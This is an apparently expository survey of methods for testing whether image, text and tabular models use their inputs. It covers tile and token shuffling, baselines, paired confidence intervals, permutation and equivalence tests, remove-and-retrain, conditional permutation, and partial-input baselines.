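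This shows how much the earlier conclusion depended on the choice of alterations, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Jiang and colleagues both replaced the shuffle with a distortion and matched the damage, so either change could have reversed the result. Blurring also weakens outlines, and in their own check it lowered one measure of shape to 0.57 of its original value. The index has a weakness too, because they used the same 800 pictures, with up to 512 numbers per picture, to find the best combinations and to calculate J_clean. Some of the separation is therefore probably memorised, and almost any alteration would reduce it. Until there is a better common scale, it is safer to report how much accuracy a network lost after a particular blur or shuffle than to rank shape against texture.

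### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Another way to avoid cutting up the picture is to scramble the features a network has extracted from it. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained a base network whose units each received information from a square between 11 and 227 pixels wide. They then froze its weights and trained a second network to combine its features from across the whole picture. They could shuffle the features' positions before passing them to the second network. The base network always processed an intact picture, so its input contained no false edges from cutting.

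Shuffling the features at test time reduced accuracy most for sketches, less for ImageNet photographs, and least for a collection of animal photographs. This makes sense because a sketch has no fur or feathers for the network to use. Accuracy fell most when the base network's squares were small.

The second network might still have reacted to the unfamiliar combinations of neighbouring features. Farahat and colleagues therefore shuffled features only among nearby positions, which did much less harm. But this is also a milder change, so the result can't fully rule out an effect of unfamiliarity. They also trained new second networks on features in one fixed scrambled order, so the networks could learn that order. Adding such a network to the base network did not improve accuracy on either collection of photographs. On sketches, it improved accuracy less than adding a network trained on features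 in the right order.

The effect also varied between ImageNet categories. With 11-pixel squares, a category's score after shuffling ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 times its score before shuffling. Zebras, brain corals and rapeseed fields were among the least affected categories, while water towers and horse carts were among the most affected. Even for sketches, making the squares wider than 47 pixels raised scores only slightly, so the networks seem to have used the arrangement of small features to recognise parts rather than whole outlines.

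### Two objects from the same tiles

A shuffled photograph usually depicts nothing, so shuffling can only lower the network's accuracy. Doshi and colleagues instead created pairs of pictures in which the same 16 tiles depict something in both arrangements, such as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. They used an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, the generator estimated one change that would make the picture look more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant, and the researchers combined the two.

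A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both objects. If it ignores the arrangement of the tiles, it will give the same answer to both pictures and score zero. Random guessing among the nine categories would succeed on 1 in 81 pairs, or 1.2%.

The scores of 86 networks varied widely, and the best approached the human score. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%. The first, trained on category labels, recognised both objects in 23.6% of pairs, while the second, SigLIP, trained on pictures with captions, did so in 77.8%. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Training networks on pictures with altered textures greatly increased their shape bias but hardly changed their scores on the pairs, so a high shape bias is poor evidence that a network uses an object's overall layout.

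Moving the tiles brings different edges together, so a network might still recognise the wolf from a small pattern across one of these borders. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNets, whose small squares can straddle a border but can't take in the whole arrangement. The three BagNets solved 1.4% to 5.5% of the pairs, or at most four of the 72, so small border patterns are unlikely to explain the high scores. The result is weaker evidence about patterns wider than 33 pixels, and BagNets are also worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

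To test the role of wider patterns, researchers limited which patches could exchange information in a middle layer of DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer that normally solves 61.1% of the pairs. The score fell sharply when each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when the researchers blocked the nearby patches and allowed the distant ones. The network therefore seems to need comparisons between distant parts of the picture.

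### Shuffling visual tokens

In many vision-language models, a vision encoder converts small squares of the picture into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that the language model reads in sequence, like words. An experimenter can shuffle these tokens just before the language model receives them. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this to LLaVA 1.5 7B, which uses 576 tokens per picture:

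| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.2% | 77.35% |
| POPE | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| GQA | 61.36% | 58.62% |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.59% | 56.26% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the model treats the tokens as an unordered bag and largely neglects their positions. The losses are small partly because of the benchmarks. The answers to POPE's questions, for example, don't depend on where an object is. When the researchers retrained the model with a single token for the whole picture, accuracy on the three benchmarks they tested fell by 8.5% at most, so most of the questions evidently don't require detailed layout.

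Shuffling tokens may also preserve information about the layout, because the encoder has already processed the intact picture and can record an object's position in the tokens themselves. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found this in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. They trained simple classifiers to predict from an object's tokens whether it was the first, second or third in a row. The classifiers were almost perfect, and even background tokens contained information about the position of nearby objects. In these models, the encoder was the main source of information about position, and the language model added to it. If LLaVA works in the same way, it could still identify which object was on the left after its tokens were shuffled.

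Models can also learn to depend more on the order of image tokens. In *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), shuffling the tokens hardly affected an ordinary model on 788 questions about spatial relations, but it hurt a model with extra training on its internal representation of pictures more. The paper presents this larger drop as an improvement because it suggests that the model had learned to use spatial structure. But the test measures only the use of token order, and the ordinary model may have read positions from the tokens' contents.

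An experimenter could test whether a model uses layout from either source by mirroring the whole picture and asking again which object is on the left. Mirroring would change the correct answer without adding seams, and the picture would still look natural unless it contained writing.

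## Measuring the difference between real and control input

Suppose a network answers 80% of questions correctly with real inputs and 60% with control inputs. The significance of this 20-point drop depends on how low the score could have gone. The drop could also be due to luck, especially if there were few questions or the network's answers were inconsistent.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is chance, which is 25% for questions with four equally likely options. This baseline is often too low, because always giving the same answer can score much higher. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (De Curtò, Plasencia et al., 2026) tested vision-language models that choose driving actions from pictures. In its traffic simulator, a program that chose actions at random crashed in 78.1% of runs, a scripted controller that knew the other vehicles' true positions crashed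 in 37.5%, and a program that always chose SLOW crashed in only 3.1%. A model can therefore crash far less often than a random program without using the pictures. Qwen3.5-9B crashed in only one of 12 runs, but it chose SLOW in 308 of 310 decisions.

Chance accuracy is also only an average, so a classifier can exceed it by luck. According to *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, some classifiers reach 70% accuracy on small two-class data sets even when the labels are uninformative. Guessing on 20 two-choice questions gets at least 14 (70%) right about 6% of the time.

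If the rest of the prompt contains clues, the best constant answer is too low a baseline. The SocialIQ benchmark asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a video is correct. Always giving the more common label scores 57.1%, and a published network that received the video, question and answer scored 64.8%. But Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, trained a network on the answers alone and reached 68.7%, because correct answers tended to have more positive wording. The published network scored below this prior-only baseline, so its 7.7-point lead over the constant answer doesn't show that it learned anything from the video.

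An experimenter can estimate the prior-only baseline by giving an existing model the questions without the input. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a collection of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on the university-level MMMU. The alternative is to train a text-only model. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) repeatedly trains one on some of the test questions and scores it on the rest. On MMMU the text-only model learned little, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures, so it must have relied mostly on earlier knowledge rather than on patterns in the test. Either method can miss some of what a model can answer without the input, so the higher estimate is the safer baseline.

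Balanced accuracy helps when one answer is much more common than the other, because it gives equal weight to questions whose correct answer is Yes and those whose correct answer is No. De Curtò and colleagues asked models whether a vehicle was close ahead. Ministral 3 recognised 99.5% of the close vehicles but only 7.4% of the cases without one. The published rates imply that about 220 of the 288 pictures showed a close vehicle, so the model's ordinary accuracy was about 78%, compared with 76% for always answering "close". Its balanced accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 50% for any constant answer.

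*SummaC* (2021) chose balanced accuracy for the same reason, as the share of positive examples in its six data sets ranged from 6% to 91%. Balanced accuracy also solves a problem from the chest X-ray study, because a model that answers No to every noise image scores 50% whatever the mix of questions. It doesn't correct for clues in the wording, though, and it makes the score less certain when one answer is rare, as in the driving pictures, where about 68 cases determine half the score.

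### How much of the score remains

The retained ratio is the control score divided by the real score, here 60/80, or 75%. (Asadi and colleagues use this ratio, with missing pictures as the control, as their "mirage score".) It can be misleading because a network that learns nothing from the control input still keeps its lucky guesses. With four options, it would keep 25/80, or 31%. The retained share of above-baseline performance removes them:

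(control − baseline) / (real − baseline) = (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35/55 = 64%

If a prior-only model scores 58%, the same formula gives 2/22, or 9%. In that case the network lost nearly everything the input could add, even though it kept three-quarters of its score. Readers need both raw scores and the baseline to tell these situations apart.

Gat and colleagues' results for LXMERT, an early vision-language model, show how much the choice matters. They shuffled the pictures among the test questions:

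| Type of question | Right picture | Shuffled picture | Most common answer | Retained ratio | Retained share above most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 85.3% | 64.6% | 49.5% | 76% | 42% |
| Number | 52.7% | 14.6% | 19.0% | 28% | −13% |
| Other | 60.9% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 28% | 23% |

By the retained ratio, LXMERT kept almost three times as much of its score on yes-or-no questions as on the others. Part of that difference comes from yes-or-no questions being easy to guess. The negative share for numbers means LXMERT did worse than if it had always given the most common answer, probably because it counted things in the wrong picture.

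Gat and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy either by the score on real input or by the gap between 100% and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The second method gives similar falls for yes-or-no questions (41%) and other questions (46%). But a weak model has little accuracy to lose, so, as they acknowledge, this method's result depends on the model's ability as well as its reliance on the input.

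No ratio works well when the real score is close to the baseline. With a real score of 27%, a control score of 26% and a baseline of 25%, the retained share is 50%, but one more correct control answer in a hundred would raise it to 100%, and one fewer would lower it to 0%. The difference in percentage points is more useful in such cases.

### Comparing the scores item by item

The same difference in scores can provide very different evidence. Suppose a network scores 2 percentage points higher with real inputs than with control inputs on 1,000 questions. It may have answered 60 questions correctly only with the real input and 40 only with the control input, or the counts may be 160 and 140. The second result is much more likely to be due to chance.

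Write w for the questions won, l for those lost and n for the total. Each question contributes a difference of 1, −1 or 0. The average difference d and its standard error SE, which measures its uncertainty, are

d = (w − l) / n

SE = √(w + l − (w − l)²/n) / n

and the 95% confidence interval is d ± 1.96 × SE. With 60 won and 40 lost, the standard error is √99.6/1000, or 1.0 percentage point, and the interval runs from about 0.0 to 4.0 points. With 160 won and 140 lost, it runs from about −1.4 to 5.4.

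With only the two scores, say 80% and 78%, an experimenter would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of questions. The interval for the difference would then be about −1.6 to 5.6 points in both cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends the paired calculation whenever two scores come from the same questions, which requires storing each answer with its question's identifier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,000 items that could not use a paired test because its results were not linked across conditions.

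The first interval only just excludes zero, so whether the difference counts as significant can depend on the choice of test. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60–40 if wins and losses were equally likely. Its exact version gives a p-value of 0.057, and a less conservative version called mid-p gives 0.046. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour mid-p over the exact version, but the two p-values here are too close to justify opposite conclusions.

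Asking a language model each question several times and averaging the results can narrow the interval. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, two typical models need to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

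### Patients, stories and other groups

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If ten questions are about the same X-ray, the network may get them all right or all wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, 1,000 questions about 100 patients provide only 100 independent results. The interval for 60 won and 40 lost would then run from −4.2 to 8.2 points.

Resampling by patient, a form of the bootstrap, takes this into account:

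1. Draw patients at random until there are as many as in the original data. The same patient may come up more than once.
2. Include all the questions about each patient drawn, with the results for both real and control inputs.
3. Calculate the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If each patient contributes only one question, this is the same as resampling by item. *MuSeToM* (2026), which compares people and language models on questions about characters' beliefs, resamples its 2,415 items by the 221 stories they come from. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

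Retrained controls have another source of uncertainty, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights may score differently. Resampling patients doesn't capture this variation, so the experimenter has to train several networks on each kind of input.

### Random draws and permutation tests

A swap or shuffle is a random draw, and one draw may be unusually easy or hard. Gat and colleagues used five random replacements for each example, then repeated the whole calculation five times and reported the mean and standard deviation. This standard deviation measures only the variation from the random replacements, since the test questions were the same each time. As *SHAPE* (2022) points out, replacements with the same correct answer and replacements with a different one can have opposite effects that cancel out in the average, so it helps to report them separately.

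Repeated shuffles also provide a permutation test. The experimenter scores the network on the real inputs, then shuffles the inputs among the examples m times and scores it each time. If b of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. If the match between inputs and examples made no difference, the real score would be equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores. With 999 shuffles and no shuffled score as high as the real one, p is 0.001. With 19 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.05, however much the network relies on the input.

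Researchers sometimes use b/m instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, consider 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The same could happen when an experimenter tests many networks with many controls.

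Shuffling blank images among examples would change nothing, so a blank control needs a different permutation. For each question, the experimenter randomly decides whether to swap the results for the real and blank inputs. *MuSeToM* uses this method to compare people with models, making 99,999 random swaps and keeping all the results from a story together.

### Claiming that there is no difference

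A non-significant test doesn't show that a network did equally well with real and control inputs. For example, when Tasnina and colleagues gave drugs one another's features, the smallest p-value was 0.73. The features may have been useless, or the test may have been too noisy to detect a modest benefit.

In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend an equivalence test for this purpose. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. If each test uses the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

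For the two earlier examples, the 90% intervals are 0.4 to 3.6 points and −0.8 to 4.8 points. Both fit within a margin of ±5 points, but neither fits within ±3. An experimenter who chose the margin after seeing the intervals could therefore choose whether to claim equivalence, which is why Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises setting it beforehand. With a margin of ±5, the first difference is statistically significant but too small to matter. The same was true in *NOLLI* (2026), where four of 12 language models scored significantly differently on Korean and English puzzles, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the margin of ±10.

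The right margin depends on how much the real input could contribute. If a network scores 80% and the prior-only baseline is 60%, the input's possible benefit is 20 points, and an experimenter might decide to ignore differences smaller than a tenth of that, or 2 points. But even with only 100 wins and losses combined among 1,000 questions, the 90% interval extends about 1.6 points each way. The observed difference would have to be under 0.4 points for the interval to stay within the margin, so a strict margin usually requires more questions.

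In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026) found that ResNet50 was 0.43 points more accurate than ViT-B/16 at classifying endoscopy images, with a 90% interval from −0.33 to 1.18, well within their margin of ±3. When they covered a small inset that the endoscope's software adds to some images, a third network, MobileViT-S, lost 9.4 points, while ResNet50 was "not significantly affected". The first comparison is good evidence that ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 are similarly accurate, but the non-significant result alone is much weaker evidence that ResNet50 ignored the inset.

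### Networks that disagree with themselves

Accuracy doesn't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another, so experimenters often count how many answers change. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answer may change even when the input doesn't. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. For six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero eliminated the disagreement in three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but not in a model they reached over the internet.

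These random changes make an accuracy difference less certain, but they don't favour either input. They do inflate a count of changed answers. Suppose a model answers Yes with probability p on the real input and q on the control input. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected rate of disagreement between the two is

½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

If a model's Yes or No answers are sampled independently, the rate at which they differ between the real and control input is the sum of two parts. The first is the rate at which two answers to the same input differ, averaged over the two inputs. The second is the square of the control's effect on the probability of Yes. A 10-point change in that probability adds only 1 point to the rate, so a small effect is easy to miss.

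Measuring self-disagreement only on the real input can hide a large effect. Suppose the model answers Yes with probability 0.6 on the real input and 0.9 on the control. It then disagrees with itself on the real input 48% of the time, but its answers to the real and control inputs differ only 42% of the time. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives −6 points, even though the control made Yes 30 points more likely. The experimenter therefore needs to repeat both inputs to measure self-disagreement on each.

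A harmless alteration provides a stricter comparison than repeating the same input. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. The swap specificity premium for chest X-rays uses the same kind of comparison, and its harmless alteration is to substitute another patient's X-ray with the same label. Yang and colleagues also found that comparing answer probabilities detects much smaller effects than counting changed answers. For example, if the probability of Yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same, but a measure based on probabilities, such as usable information, would detect the fall.

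### Choosing driving actions from pictures

De Curtò and colleagues applied several of these ideas to five models accessed over the internet. Each model received 144 overhead pictures of a road and had to choose LEFT, RIGHT, STRAIGHT, SLOW or STOP. The researchers repeated each request with the same picture and with altered inputs, including a grey image, random pixels and no image.

In one paper, a model's noise floor, s, is the rate at which its action changes when it is shown the same picture again. The index of image dependence, IDI, is the rate at which the action changes when a grey image replaces the picture. The adjusted index is IDI − s, and a model counts as above the noise floor if its IDI is more than 1.5 times s.

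| Model | Noise floor | IDI | Adjusted index | Clears the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.021 | 0.604 | 0.583 | yes |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 0.125 | 0.778 | 0.653 | yes |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.410 | 0.993 | 0.583 | yes |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.792 | 0.771 | −0.021 | no |

Four models score above the floor set by the repeated pictures, but the researchers excluded one of them, Kimi-K2.6, from their conclusions because 28% of its replies contained no usable action. Kimi-K3 changed its action slightly more often when shown the identical picture again than when shown a grey one. Without the repeated pictures, it would have seemed to depend strongly on the image.

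De Curtò and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K3 acts at random with respect to the image, at least under the settings they used. On real pictures it repeated its action 21% of the time, close to the 20% expected from an even draw among five actions, which supports their conclusion. But the adjusted index can't show whether the grey image had an effect, because a model that picks evenly among five actions on real pictures will match its grey-image action 20% of the time, even if it always stops for grey. A separate test found that Kimi-K3's mix of actions varied with the type of image (p < 0.0001), so the model may have reacted to the missing road.

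A model can score above the floor without using the details of the road scene. MiniCPM-V-4.5 has a perfect adjusted index because it stopped for every grey image, but it chose SLOW for 142 of the 144 real pictures. It distinguished roads from blank images but barely distinguished one road scene from another. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better. The vehicle ahead was typically 5 metres away when the model stopped, about 27 metres away when it slowed and about 33 when it chose LEFT. Yet when the researchers mirrored the 50 pictures for which it had chosen LEFT, it never switched to RIGHT. Cosmos3 also distinguished near from far, though less precisely, and failed the same mirror test.

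The index also depends on which pictures are tested. Qwen stopped for every grey image and for 57 of the real pictures, so those 57 count as unchanged even if it stopped because it recognised a vehicle. Its IDI would have been lower if the test had included more close vehicles. De Curtò and colleagues found the same problem with a simple program, which had an IDI of only 0.083 even though they had designed it to use the pixels.

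The choice of control made the biggest difference for SmolVLM, a small model that the researchers ran themselves. It chose the same action as with the original picture 90% of the time when they substituted a grey image, but only 10% of the time when they supplied no image. The grey-image result suggests that SmolVLM mostly needed an image of some kind, but an experimenter who tested it only without images would conclude that it relied heavily on what the pictures showed. The effect of the grey image also depended on the prompt. In a separate test, substituting a grey image changed 11% of SmolVLM's actions with the standard prompt, 53% with a minimal prompt, and none when the prompt included solved examples.

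## Why an unchanged or a fallen score can mislead

Even when the difference in score between real and control inputs is far too large to be chance, it may have a cause other than the loss of the information under test. The score can also stay the same when the network uses that information all the time.

### Unfamiliar pixels

A network's score can fall because altered images are unfamiliar to it, even when they still contain much of the information needed to classify them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But new networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Neighbouring pixels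 are usually alike, so a network could probably learn to classify most of the photographs from the remaining tenth.

Hooker and colleagues based a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, on this idea. It evaluates attribution methods, which score each pixel by how much it supposedly contributed to a network's answer:

1. Train a network on the original pictures, and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
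2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each picture with the average value of each colour channel. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from random starting weights on each altered training set. Hooker and colleagues trained five per set.
4. Score the new networks on test pictures with the same alteration.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels, and compare.

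If a method finds the pixels that matter, replacing them should lower the score more than replacing random ones. When the network was retrained on the altered images, three popular methods of the time (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random choice and often did worse. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better. Without retraining, the three popular methods had seemed to work because replacing almost any pixels reduced accuracy sharply.

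Retraining removes the effect of unfamiliarity, but the new network may solve the task in a different way from the original, as a network retrained on identity codes may. An artificial example from the same study illustrates this, although Hooker and colleagues use it to argue for retraining. Each data point x consists of 16 numbers:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four places, so only the first four of the 16 numbers depend on z. The disturbance η affects all 16, and each number also has its own separate noise, ε. When the researchers removed the 12 numbers that don't depend on z, a linear model with fixed weights quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none. They treat the first result as misleading. But the 12 numbers contain information about η, so the original model could use them to cancel the disturbance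 in the other four, and probably did. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance by comparing the four numbers with one another.

Statisticians call such inputs suppressors. In a simpler case, the label y and a disturbance s are each +1 or −1 at random, and the network receives two cues, y + s and s. A network that subtracts the second cue from the first is always right. If we scramble the second cue, accuracy falls to 75%, even though that cue alone predicts the label no better than a coin toss. The network relied on it only to correct the first cue. In a photograph, the wall behind an object could serve as the second cue by showing how bright the light was.

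### Shuffled columns and impossible people

With tabular data, experimenters often shuffle one column at test time and use the rise in error to measure that feature's importance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this can be highly misleading when features are correlated. (This is the statistician Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker, who led the ROAR study.) If a data set records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men. The model then has to extrapolate to combinations unlike any in its training data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou published a later version of the argument in 2021.

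One experiment demonstrated the problem on artificial data with ten features whose true effects were known. The first five had equal effects. When all the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three equal-effect features, and often above a feature whose true weight was 20% larger. A linear model still gave the right ranking because it extrapolates linearly and the true relationship was linear.

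A second example shows why a random forest goes wrong. The answer depends only on x₁, but x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁, so the training data contain almost no examples with a high x₁ and a low x₂. For such inputs, a decision tree averages the nearest training examples in the same partition, which may have high values of both features or low values of both. The forest's prediction therefore changes with x₂ in this nearly empty region, and shuffling x₂ makes it look important, though it hardly matters for real examples.

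One remedy is conditional permutation, which shuffles only the part of a feature that the others can't predict. With a table of children's ages and heights, for example, the experimenter predicts each child's height from age, shuffles the prediction errors among the children, and adds them to the predictions. A four-year-old may become unusually tall for four but doesn't get a teenager's height.

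Some of the new values can still be impossible, because a deviation that is common at fifteen may be far too large at four. To prevent this, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, first use the ranks of each feature's values to convert them to a normal distribution. They then shuffle the deviations on that scale and convert the results back, so every new value stays within the feature's range in the data.

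Ordinary shuffling can give a feature a far higher score than the conditional method does. On a data set of Boston house prices, Borgonovo and colleagues tested a linear regression with interaction terms, which explained about 92% of the variance in prices. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220, compared with about 0.7 for the conditional method. The variance of the prices was 84, so giving every house the prediction for another house at random would have produced a squared error of at most about twice that, or 169. Losing information can't explain a larger rise, so the model must have made wild predictions. A neural network on the same data was much less affected. Both methods identified the same features as most important to it, although ordinary shuffling gave one of them about four times the importance that the conditional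 method did.

Conditional permutation needs another model to predict each feature from the rest, and that model's errors carry over into the result. Borgonovo and colleagues can guarantee realistic combinations only if the features have a joint normal distribution after the conversion, an assumption that would be hard to defend for the pixels of a photograph. The method also measures only what a feature adds to the others. In the artificial data, the true conditional importance of each correlated feature was about a fifth of what it would have been without the correlation. If the other features predict a feature perfectly, there are no deviations to shuffle, and its importance is zero even if the network uses only that feature.

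The alternative is to shuffle the feature and retrain the model, which also avoids extrapolation but has the same limitation. Hooker and Mentch tried this on data about hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important when it was shuffled without retraining but unimportant after retraining, perhaps because the retrained model could use the season and other weather records instead.

### Three copies of one cue

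When the same evidence appears in several places in the input, removing one copy may not change a network's score. Suppose a network adds three cues, each worth +1 or −1 and always equal to the label, and outputs the sign of the total. If we scramble one cue, the other two still determine the sign, and accuracy stays at 100%. If we scramble any two independently, the network is wrong only when both point to the wrong label, which happens a quarter of the time, so accuracy is 75%. If we scramble all three, accuracy is 50%.

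An experimenter who tested the cues one at a time would conclude that the network relied on none of them. Cues must therefore also be scrambled jointly, and the method matters. Instead of scrambling two cues separately, we can take both from the same other example, so that they still agree with each other. If they are wrong, they outvote the third cue, and accuracy drops to 50%. The table includes a second network that uses only the first cue:

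| Scrambled cues | Network that adds all three, separate scrambles | Same network, shared scramble | Network that uses only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Second and third | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| All three | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both networks score 100% on real inputs, and only their scores on scrambled inputs distinguish them. Training a new network on the scrambled inputs would show nothing about either one, because the new network could reach 100% as long as one cue remained intact.

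Testing every combination of cues soon becomes impractical, since 20 cues have more than a million combinations. An experimenter can instead group strongly correlated features and scramble each group as a whole. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of features together and then retraining. To deal with duplicates, ROAR removes larger and larger shares of the input; the score should drop sharply once the last copy is gone.

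Real data can contain the same evidence twice, and a network may hardly use the second copy. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks that sort brain scans into four classes. Blacking out everything except the brain lowered their accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. On its own, that result could mean either that the background was useless or that it duplicated evidence in the brain. Blacking out the brain instead lowered accuracy to between 25.8% and 40.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

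The background did contain useful information. Simple classifiers reached 84.1% to 88.5% on the background alone, using features from networks that had not been trained on brain scans. The networks trained on the scans therefore seem to have relied mainly on the brain, although a head with a black area in place of the brain is also an unfamiliar input. Another set of networks trained on the same scans might well learn to use the background.

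### Shortcuts that need both parts of the input

Partial-input baselines, such as a model that receives only the hypothesis of an SNLI sentence pair, can expose a shortcut in a data set. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a low score from such a baseline doesn't prove that the data set has no shortcuts. They made three copies of every SNLI pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A model that receives only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't beat chance, while a model that also receives the premise can take the label directly from it.

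A baseline that uses only the premise would catch this, so Feng and colleagues built a second version that neither baseline can catch. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
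| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and column. If the nine combinations are equally common, either word alone provides no information about the label, and the two together provide log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. A network could therefore score 100% from these two words without understanding any of the sentences.

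To look for such patterns in the real SNLI, Feng and colleagues gave BERT the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers often treat as the hard ones. For example, "camera" helped BERT label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. In similar training pairs, children were smiling at a camera in the premise and crying in the hypothesis. No person would say that a camera contradicts crying, but the word is a reasonable hint about the scene. How far this counts as a fault is therefore a matter of judgement.

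Filtering a data set with partial-input models has the same limit. The multiple-choice benchmark SWAG contains wrong answers selected because such models and other simple classifiers couldn't spot them, but BERT, a stronger model with the full input, solved the benchmark easily. Removing the questions that vision-language models can answer without a picture also leaves any shortcut that combines the question with the picture, as when models inferred objects in POPE's photographs from the type of scene. Experimenters can test for a suspected shortcut of this kind with examples where it leads to the wrong answer, but as Feng and colleagues say, nobody can list every shortcut a model might use.

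### Evidence that survives the control

A control may also leave the score unchanged because it failed to remove the evidence. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) describes a model that predicted chest X-ray findings from radiologists' written reports. Masking the names of the findings lowered its AUC of 0.979 by 0.005, and masking a longer list of terms lowered it by 0.006. The masked reports still described location, severity and treatment, so the small fall doesn't show that the original model made little use of the names. A different score, which gives more weight to correctly identifying rare findings, fell much further, from 0.836 to 0.784 with the names masked and 0.750 with the longer list masked.

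Sometimes preprocessing removes most of an alteration before the picture reaches the network. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) blurred photographs or added noise to them, and estimated how strongly picture clarity affected vision-language models' answers. For three models that shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels, the estimates were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01, because shrinking had removed most of the damage. When the researchers altered the pictures after resizing them, the estimates rose to between 0.31 and 0.33. Before concluding that a network tolerates an alteration, an experimenter should inspect the picture in the form the network receives.

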